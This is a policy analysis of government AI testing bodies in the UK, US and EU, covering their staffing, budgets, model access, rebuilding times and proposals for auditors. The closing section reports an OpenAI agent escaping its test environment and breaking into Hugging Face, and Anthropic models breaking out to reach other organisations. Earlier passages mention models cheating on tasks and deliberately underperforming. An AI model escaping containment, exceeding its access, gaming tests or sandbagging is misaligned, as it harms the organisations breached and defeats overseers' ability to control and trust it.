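| May 2024 | Over 30 | – | First results published |
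| November 2024 | – | – | 16 models tested so far |
| December 2025 | – | – | Over 30 models tested so far |
| November 2026 | Over 100 | – | – |

Hogarth chose combined years of experience as the main measure of progress. It is better than headcount for a team that needs experts, but one veteran can raise the total as much as several capable beginners. It also doesn't account for how much time each person gives to the job. For example, Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford.

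Hogarth (2023) announced in *Second progress report* that the total had tripled between September and October 2023. It grew by only 12% between November and January. Two early recruits had also moved on by February. David Krueger returned to academia after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce had announced as a research director in October, changed to a looser collaboration.

*AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported that the UK team had been working for almost eight months and had begun testing unreleased models. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave the first published results in May, from tests of models already on the market. The team therefore took about eight months to start testing and eleven to publish any results.

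Much of this speed came from hiring people who had already learned most of what they needed at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, or at universities and research charities. The Economic Research Service had the same advantage when it replaced its economists after the move to Kansas City.

The early results also overstate what the government could do by itself. The taskforce had 11 partner organisations by October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024, and some of them helped build the tests. Outside help is a sensible way to start, but it means the first test doesn't quite mark when Britain had in-house capacity.

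Access to models was harder to get than staff. Nine leading companies had agreed at the November 2023 summit to let governments test their next models before and after release, but some did not do so, at least at first. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a parliamentary committee found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and wanted the government to name any company that had refused. By November 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with the institute.

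### Money, pay and political backing

The taskforce began with £100 million and a chair who reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised it the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. But the AI taskforce still had to follow the Treasury's usual spending controls and its department's rules on conflicts of interest. Its first director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office, so he knew whom to contact when those rules caused delays.

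Recruiting researchers was the hardest part. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that October, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." It still had to pay more than the civil service usually does. In 2025 the institute advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, combining an ordinary civil service salary with a technical allowance.

The top of that range is about $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the 2025 limit on most US federal salaries at almost the same amount, $195,200. Both are far below the median pay of software engineers in the AI industry, which the think tank puts at over $500,000. Because the British and US figures are so similar, the pay limit alone can't explain why Britain hired so many more people than the US, although the same salary may compare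 better with local alternatives in London than in San Francisco.

The citizenship requirement may explain more. The US centre hires only US citizens, although most employees of American AI developers are foreign nationals, according to the America First Policy Institute. The British team recruited worldwide. The US personnel office has already let agencies skip the usual ranking of candidates for technical AI posts, so slow selection is probably not the main obstacle.

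Part of the UK taskforce's appeal to researchers in 2023 was the chance to build the first team of its kind in any G7 government, at a time when prime ministers had suddenly started paying attention to AI. A government rebuilding a team that its predecessor had cut would have to recruit without that novelty.

### What UK AISI has produced since

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute tested 16 models in its first year and more than 30 in total by the end of its second. The yearly number therefore hardly rose while the staff grew considerably, but it is a poor measure of the work because testing an agent on a long task takes far more effort than asking a chatbot questions. In 2025 the institute also published its first report on trends in AI capabilities, found dozens of weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse, and ran a study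 of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

UK AISI doesn't certify models as safe, and it withholds results that contain sensitive material. Outsiders therefore can't check most of its work, and the best evidence of its quality is how developers use it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

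Ministers also seem to listen to the institute. In November 2026 it said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports this alongside Prime Minister Andy Burnham's warning that AI could advance faster than people can control it. Burnham wanted the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027. He might have said the same without the institute, but its technical judgement supported him.

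The institute has had a lot of leadership turnover for its age. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, succeeded Ilott in September 2025. By November 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Of the three research directors announced by early 2024, only Chris Summerfield still appeared among the leaders on the institute's website.

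These departures probably did less harm than might be expected from their number. Leung stayed on as vice-chair, and Ilott now runs the AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported. Their successors can still ask them questions. The chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, has been at the institute from the beginning.

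The institute's dependence on political goodwill is a larger weakness. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to give it a basis in law, but in July 2026 it still had no direct regulatory powers. The goodwill has so far lasted through a change of governing party and a later change of prime minister.

### The US centre before 2026

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the US AI Safety Institute, which the government placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. That November it published its first pre-deployment evaluation, of an Anthropic model it had tested jointly with its British counterpart. It took about a year from its announcement to publish its first test, while the British institute, which had far more money, took eleven months.

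The centre's later troubles therefore didn't come from an especially slow start. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. The cuts that shrank NIST by 17% began around the same time, but it isn't clear how much they affected the centre.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept testing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, though many people had expected it to give up safety work and promote AI instead. It also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Britain renamed its institute that year too, saying it wanted to concentrate on security risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and continued testing.

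The centre had 20 to 30 full-time staff, according to the America First Policy Institute. The president's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it 17 tasks on top of those Lutnick had announced. Its six teams averaged no more than five people each. If one of five cybersecurity specialists leaves, the team may lose all its knowledge of one kind of attack.

In December 2025 the centre still expected to grow. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited applications from engineers, AI researchers, biologists and people with other relevant skills.

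### The US centre in 2026

In April 2026 the government appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. The White House removed him four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him, then resigned in July after three months. Fall gave no public reason, according to Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

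The centre's access to models improved during the same months. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release, and it renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But all of these agreements are voluntary. The Commerce Department soon removed the description of the new ones from its website without explanation.

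In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. The ban may have started late in the month or allowed exceptions, because NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and ABC News reported in November that the centre still wasn't publishing its research.

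The centre continued testing, and in July it tested Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. In the summer of 2026 it still had the capacity to test but had lost permission to tell the public what it found, so judging it by its publications alone would wrongly suggest that the capacity was gone. A new administration could restore that permission in a day, but replacing the staff would take much longer if they left because nobody was using their work.

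Some have left, but ABC News doesn't report how many. When NIST updated the careers page of the centre, which by then had its third name, on 30 September 2026, none of the six teams was hiring, although one was still taking part in a research fellowship scheme. The teams may have been full, but the centre had been looking for many kinds of specialist nine months earlier, and a body of 25 people with 8% annual attrition loses two a year even without political upheaval.

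### Reconciling the budget figures

ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 and reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much. Transformer's figure is higher because it includes half of a $10 million loan that the centre receives over two years from a government fund for modernising technology.

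UK AISI's £66 million is worth about $88 million. That is 5.9 times $15 million, which matches Transformer's comparison, and 8.8 times $10 million, so "one-eighth" slightly overstates US funding relative to the UK's. The America First Policy Institute's total of $30 million since 2024 is also consistent with $10 million a year for three years. The $10 million figure is the better guide to how many permanent staff the centre can afford, because a two-year loan can't fund salaries in the third year.

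The centre has $15 million for 20 to 30 people, or $500,000 to $750,000 each, so it isn't obviously underfunded for its size. UK AISI has at most $880,000 for each of its technical staff, and less per person if its other employees are counted. Both spend much of their money on things other than pay. UK AISI also has priority access to public supercomputers, so the gap in resources per person is wider than its budget suggests.

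### Strong staff with little say

People who disagree about much else think highly of the centre's staff. Transformer, which is critical of how the administration has treated the centre, calls its technical talent some of the strongest in Washington. It names Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models. He was also on the British taskforce's first advisory board in 2023, which suggests how few people have such expertise. The America First Policy Institute, which supports President Trump's AI policy, describes the centre as the government's "densest concentration of AI talent". Both judgements are about reputation and predate the latest departures, but they make it hard to argue that the centre lacks ability.

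The centre has had little influence on the biggest decisions. The administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the models a few days before they went offline. Officials also briefed Fall on what the models could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the test results counted for little. More testers would not have changed that, because the government already had an evaluation to use.

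Transformer also notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic documents that credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities list none found by the US centre. This is weaker evidence, because the centre may report its findings privately, especially if it has worked with classified information.

In October the administration tried to bring the centre closer to those decisions. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said the change was needed because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

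Critics told ABC News they feared the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The British experience partly supports the second view, because closeness to the head of government seems to have helped UK AISI. Hogarth reported to the prime minister from the start, and Leung was the prime minister's AI adviser while serving as the institute's chief technology officer.

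But UK AISI still publishes its findings, including its unwelcome conclusion about current safety methods. Reporting to the White House would be less worrying if the centre could also publish unwelcome findings. Its duties already conflict, since it tests American companies' models, acts as their main contact in government and opposes foreign rules that it considers burdensome to them. Without published reports, outsiders can't tell which of those duties it puts first.

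### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office in early 2024 to help carry out the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The office opened that June, largely with officials from an existing Commission department. The Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people, and by mid-2025 it had more than 125.

The EU AI Office had nearly met its staffing target within about a year and had more staff than UK AISI, but comparing the two headcounts is misleading. The office's staff include lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, and it also funds research and encourages businesses to use AI. Only one of its five original units was responsible for AI safety. The office opened without a lead scientific adviser and was still advertising the post in late 2024. Like the US centre, it recruits mainly citizens of its own jurisdiction, at public-sector salaries.

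The EU body has a much stronger legal position than its UK and US counterparts. Developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model without the developer's consent, ask for access to source code and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

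The office had a year to prepare between the duties taking effect and its enforcement powers beginning. Most leading Western developers signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission sought outside contractors, for about €9 million, to help assess risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The law also lets it appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations.

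In August 2026 the office was therefore probably better prepared to demand and read companies' documents than to test a frontier model by itself. That may be enough if its own scientists can tell a good contractor's report from a bad one, which is the "intelligent customer" arrangement again. The office would need about a dozen people to make that work, and the total of 125 staff doesn't show whether it has them.

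### Why the three turned out differently

| | UK AISI | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (November 2026) | 20 to 30 full-time (before the latest departures) | Over 125 of all kinds (mid-2025) |
| Annual budget | £66 million, or about $88 million | $10 million, or $15 million with a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| First pre-deployment evaluation | Begun within about eight months | Published after about a year | Power to test without consent since August 2026 |
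| Power to make developers cooperate | No | No | Yes |

Britain had money, flexible pay and a prime minister's support at the same time, and could recruit experts whom others had trained. It's impossible to tell from a single case which of these mattered most. The US comparison suggests that skilled recruits and access to models are enough for a testing body to start work but not to grow. The US centre published its first evaluation almost as quickly as the British institute, then stayed small when it didn't get the same money and support.

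The three bodies' influence isn't proportional to their size. The EU AI Office, the largest by headcount, gets its authority from a law. With half the staff, it would have the same authority but less capacity to use it. UK AISI has no such law and relies on ministers who want its advice and companies that want its help. The US centre has respected experts and agreements with five major developers, but the decision-makers in the Mythos case were not required to wait for its answer and apparently did not wait.

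Britain's eight months was also the time it took to build a new institute, and a government rebuilding lost capacity might not have the same conditions. The institute's first recruits had no reason to expect a minister to remove their director within a week or forbid them to publish. Both have happened at the US centre, and anyone it tries to hire after 2026 will know that.

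## What the recovery times imply for testing frontier AI

If the US centre lost its remaining experts and took two years to replace them, the leading companies would release about 30 AI models in the meantime. An AI testing body that took this long to rebuild would return to a harder job, whereas a nuclear or aviation regulator would return to much the same one, because reactor designs and airliners change little in two years.

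### How many model generations fit into a recovery

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how fast they improve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled professionals on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives AI agents the same tasks. From the results, METR estimates each model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long a model can work alone, because agents usually finish faster than people do.

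According to METR (2026), the longest time horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. More recent growth has been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR updated in November 2026 and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

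METR's website also gives a rough count of new models. In the year to 8 May 2026, METR added measurements for 13 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and named two more that it hadn't yet measured. A few of the 15 were minor updates, but the list leaves out other companies, and METR doesn't claim that it is complete.

The table assumes that the rates stay constant.

| Recovery time | Where it comes from | Doublings, one every 196 days | Doublings, one every four months | Models released, 15 a year |
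|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Farm agencies' return to roughly their old size | 3.7 | 6 | 30 |
| 8 years | Staffing model, after losing half the experts | 14.9 | 24 | 120 |
| 11 years | Air traffic controllers | 20.5 | 33 | 165 |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Six doublings would raise that to about 770 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. At the slower rate, it would reach about four weeks of work in two years. Twenty-four doublings would raise it to about 100,000 working years, which is not a useful forecast. The longer rows show only that nobody can plan today for the models a testing body would face after an eight-year recovery.

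Progress could also be faster than either rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. That study used a different index, so the result doesn't convert directly into time horizons. But if the doubling time fell to two months, there would be 12 doublings in two years.

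### Whether task length is the right comparison

Critics of the time horizon disagree about how much it shows. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

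In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the more basic objection that real work is much messier than a benchmark. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths projected from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI has recorded internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections did. These gaps are a good reason not to use the chart to predict how soon AI will replace researchers. They matter less for testers, because some of the abilities that worry governments most, such as breaking into computer systems, involve the kind of well-defined task that METR measures.

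Counting releases avoids the argument about difficulty. But neither doublings nor releases measure a testing team's workload directly, since a model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't take twice as many people to test. The more immediate problem is that tests become unreliable as models improve. METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, and by 8 May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It didn't publish results with much longer tasks until November. So a specialist team that hadn't lost its staff still spent about six months without a reliable measure of the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

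If a government body took two years to rehire, many of its old tests would be too easy to show differences between new models. Even with as many staff and assessments as before, it could be further behind the models than it was before it lost its staff.

### Reasons AI testing might recover faster

The teams that test frontier AI are small. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the US centre would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the president's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. It puts the full cost of an employee at about $350,000 a year. After IFP's allowances for overheads, computing and contracts, the larger budget would pay for roughly 185 people and the smaller one for just under 60. By comparison, the FAA had to replace about 10,000 controllers. Even so, UK AISI took about three years to reach around 100 people, with more money and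 political support than the US centre has had.

Part of the capacity is software, which remains when staff leave. IFP argues that a centre could hire extra engineers at first to build its tests and later move the engineers to other work, because the tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". That seems optimistic for tests of how far an ability extends, given METR's experience in 2026. It may be true of tests with a fixed question, such as whether a model will give instructions for making a particular pathogen.

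Running an existing test doesn't take long. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so 15 models a year would take one team 15 to 30 weeks if nothing went wrong. That estimate covers only METR's own tasks. A government would also want to test whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, and IFP expects the centre to develop some of those tests with other departments.

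AI agents can do some of the work. METR already uses language models and keyword searches to flag attempts in which a model may have cheated, and several people then check the flagged ones. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, Newsroom America reports, its staff considered none of the designs useful. This suggests that AI can reduce the number of people needed to run tests and read the results, but can't yet replace the few who decide what to test, who are probably the hardest to recruit. That may change, since models could improve a great deal during a long recovery.

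Governments can also borrow staff. US law lets agencies take people on secondment from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, but most AI experts work for companies. The America First Policy Institute wants to extend a Pentagon exchange scheme for company employees to AI jobs across the government. It also proposes a "Tech Force Reserve", whose members would keep their private-sector jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. IFP calls secondments a stopgap and doubts that they could staff even the minimal version of the centre. Reservists from AI companies would also have a conflict of interest if they tested their employer's models or a rival's. This conflict would matter less in the institute's proposed Pentagon pilot, where reservists would mostly help the armed forces use AI.

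### Reasons it might recover more slowly

Pay is the most familiar obstacle, and salary is only part of it. The America First Policy Institute points out that people who leave an AI company for the government may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Bonuses usually can't raise a federal employee's total pay above $250,600. IFP thinks senior researchers will need salaries above the normal limit, but notes that NIST already has the legal authority to offer them, so paying them doesn't require a new law.

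Testing skills also go out of date quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. Anthropic had released a model only two and a half months after its previous one, and METR's estimate had jumped from about five hours to about 12, with a range of 5 to 66. If forecasts made by METR staff can go out of date that fast, a tester who has been away for two years will need to relearn part of the job, so rehiring former staff would save less time than it did with air traffic controllers.

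However, recovering lost experience matters less in a field where nobody has long experience, so the controllers' eleven-year recovery is probably the worst guide of the three.

Access may be the slowest part to restore because it depends largely on companies' consent. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on evidence readers couldn't see.

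Government bodies have had trouble with access too. IFP reports that the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still couldn't use Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. An executive order of June 2026 may help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order sets up classified tests of cyber ability and asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days with the most capable models before trusted partners receive them. That is far longer than UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but companies can decline to take part.

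Two to four years seems a reasonable guess for rebuilding a testing body after a deep cut, provided it has money and keeps its access. The low end assumes it can hire people who already know the field, and the high end allows for a damaged reputation as an employer. Between 30 and 60 models would come out during that time.

### Proposals for the US centre

Most American proposals address one or two of these weaknesses and leave others in place.

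| Proposal | Weakness it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Put the centre into law, with $20 million a year | An administration can easily sideline or close it | Voluntary access; still a small budget |
| Raise its budget to $100 million a year | Too few staff for its duties | Whether anyone acts on its findings |
| Move it out of NIST | Possible conflict with its department's aims | Political control, by different officials |
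| License outside auditors | Too few government testers | Companies don't have to follow the advice |
| Create an independent clearing house | Companies choose who checks them | Companies can opt out |
| Use secondments and reserve staff | Shortage of skilled people | Short stays and conflicts of interest |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the centre a legal basis. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient". He offered one amendment for $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both. According to Transformer, a House rule prevents such a bill from exceeding the appropriations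 committee's ceiling, which was then $20 million.

The full House appears not to have voted on the bill by early December 2026. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $27 million for the centre, according to IFP, which is more than the bill would authorise. The bill's main benefit is therefore the legal status it would give the centre. According to Transformer, this would protect the centre from a hostile administration and help it attract staff. Legal status might help in these ways, but it didn't save the Office of Technology Assessment.

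The larger sum, $100 million, comes from the Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Kelley (2026) reported on it in June in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Most Democrats thought its override of state laws was too broad, and by July Transformer gave it almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so it still seems to be a draft as of December 2026.

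Its drafters have tried to pass parts of it separately. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one such bill, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers.

The draft would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the organisations that audit AI models. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls only for a study of a move. Some legislators have discussed moving the centre to a different department, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with a safety body's work. The Energy Department, for example, has national security expertise and supercomputers. A move within Washington shouldn't drive staff away as the farm agencies' relocation did, but it wouldn't have prevented the political interference of 2026.

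### Outside auditors and the White House Accord

The US government is already turning to outside auditors. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) adds that the government may let the industry set up its own safety and security standards body.

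Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Companies will therefore choose their auditors before everyone knows what the auditors should check.

The clearing house proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would take that choice away from participating companies. A federal body would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, funded by fees from those companies. The organisation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions and growing partisan influence will erode the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so agencies should oversee private auditors instead of doing the checking themselves. But the clearing house would also be under federal oversight, so partisan influence could affect it too.

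Under the June executive order, the head of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for dangerous cyber ability and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. In a related proposal, the Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check that work. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. These checks would take time and money, and the centres would need specialists of their own. Still, the arrangement resembles the nuclear regulator's use of national laboratories more than the FAA's reliance on Boeing.

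With either kind of auditor, the government still has to be an "intelligent customer", with staff who can tell whether the auditor got the model's best performance. That depends on the tools the model had, its computing budget and whether it deliberately underperformed. METR runs each task six times, then checks whether failures came from too small a budget and whether successes came from cheating. An official who doesn't know to ask about this could accept a reassuring result from a weak test. Officials also need to see the evidence that a company removes from the public report and repeat a sample of the tests themselves.

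Perhaps 15 to 20 people could check the auditors for six companies, with three or four specialists for each main risk and a few engineers to run the software. This is only a guess, but the US centre had at least that many people in the summer of 2026. The US may therefore already employ enough people, if they stay and their many other tasks leave them time. They would also need a dependable right to see the auditors' evidence, which voluntary commitments don't give them.

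### The case against a large in-house body

The shortage of experts is a stronger argument than cost against building something much bigger. IFP compares its $84 million to the price of one F-35 fighter, and calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to spend the same share of its budget as Britain does on UK AISI. IFP also says that companies already do general ability tests well, and that outsiders can do much of the research on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack. If the government hired another 150 experts, some would come from the auditors and universities that now do this work.

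The risk of political control is a stronger argument, and people on both sides make it. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to bar the centre from diversity work because it fears that a later administration will impose such work. Critics of the current administration worry about suppressed findings. A larger staff wouldn't remove either danger and would make the centre more useful to whoever controlled it. It would also let a single decision disperse more of the country's expertise. If research centres and independent auditors employed some of the experts, a later government could recruit or borrow from them while it rebuilt.

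Outside bodies can't replace a core government team because they depend on developers for access and often for fees. The best compromise is probably a government team that is large enough to check others' tests and run the classified ones, but leaves most routine testing to others. IFP's minimal version, with just under 60 people, is closer to that than its full version.

A government would also need such a team if it suddenly wanted more capacity. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that little may happen until "some scary thing happens", after which there could be a lot of interest in expanding the centre. Something like that has arguably happened already. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic later warned that its own models had broken out and gained access to other organisations.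 In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, responded by forming an AI safety caucus (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). If a worse incident leads to funding for expansion, the centre will be able to train only as many recruits as its remaining experts can teach.
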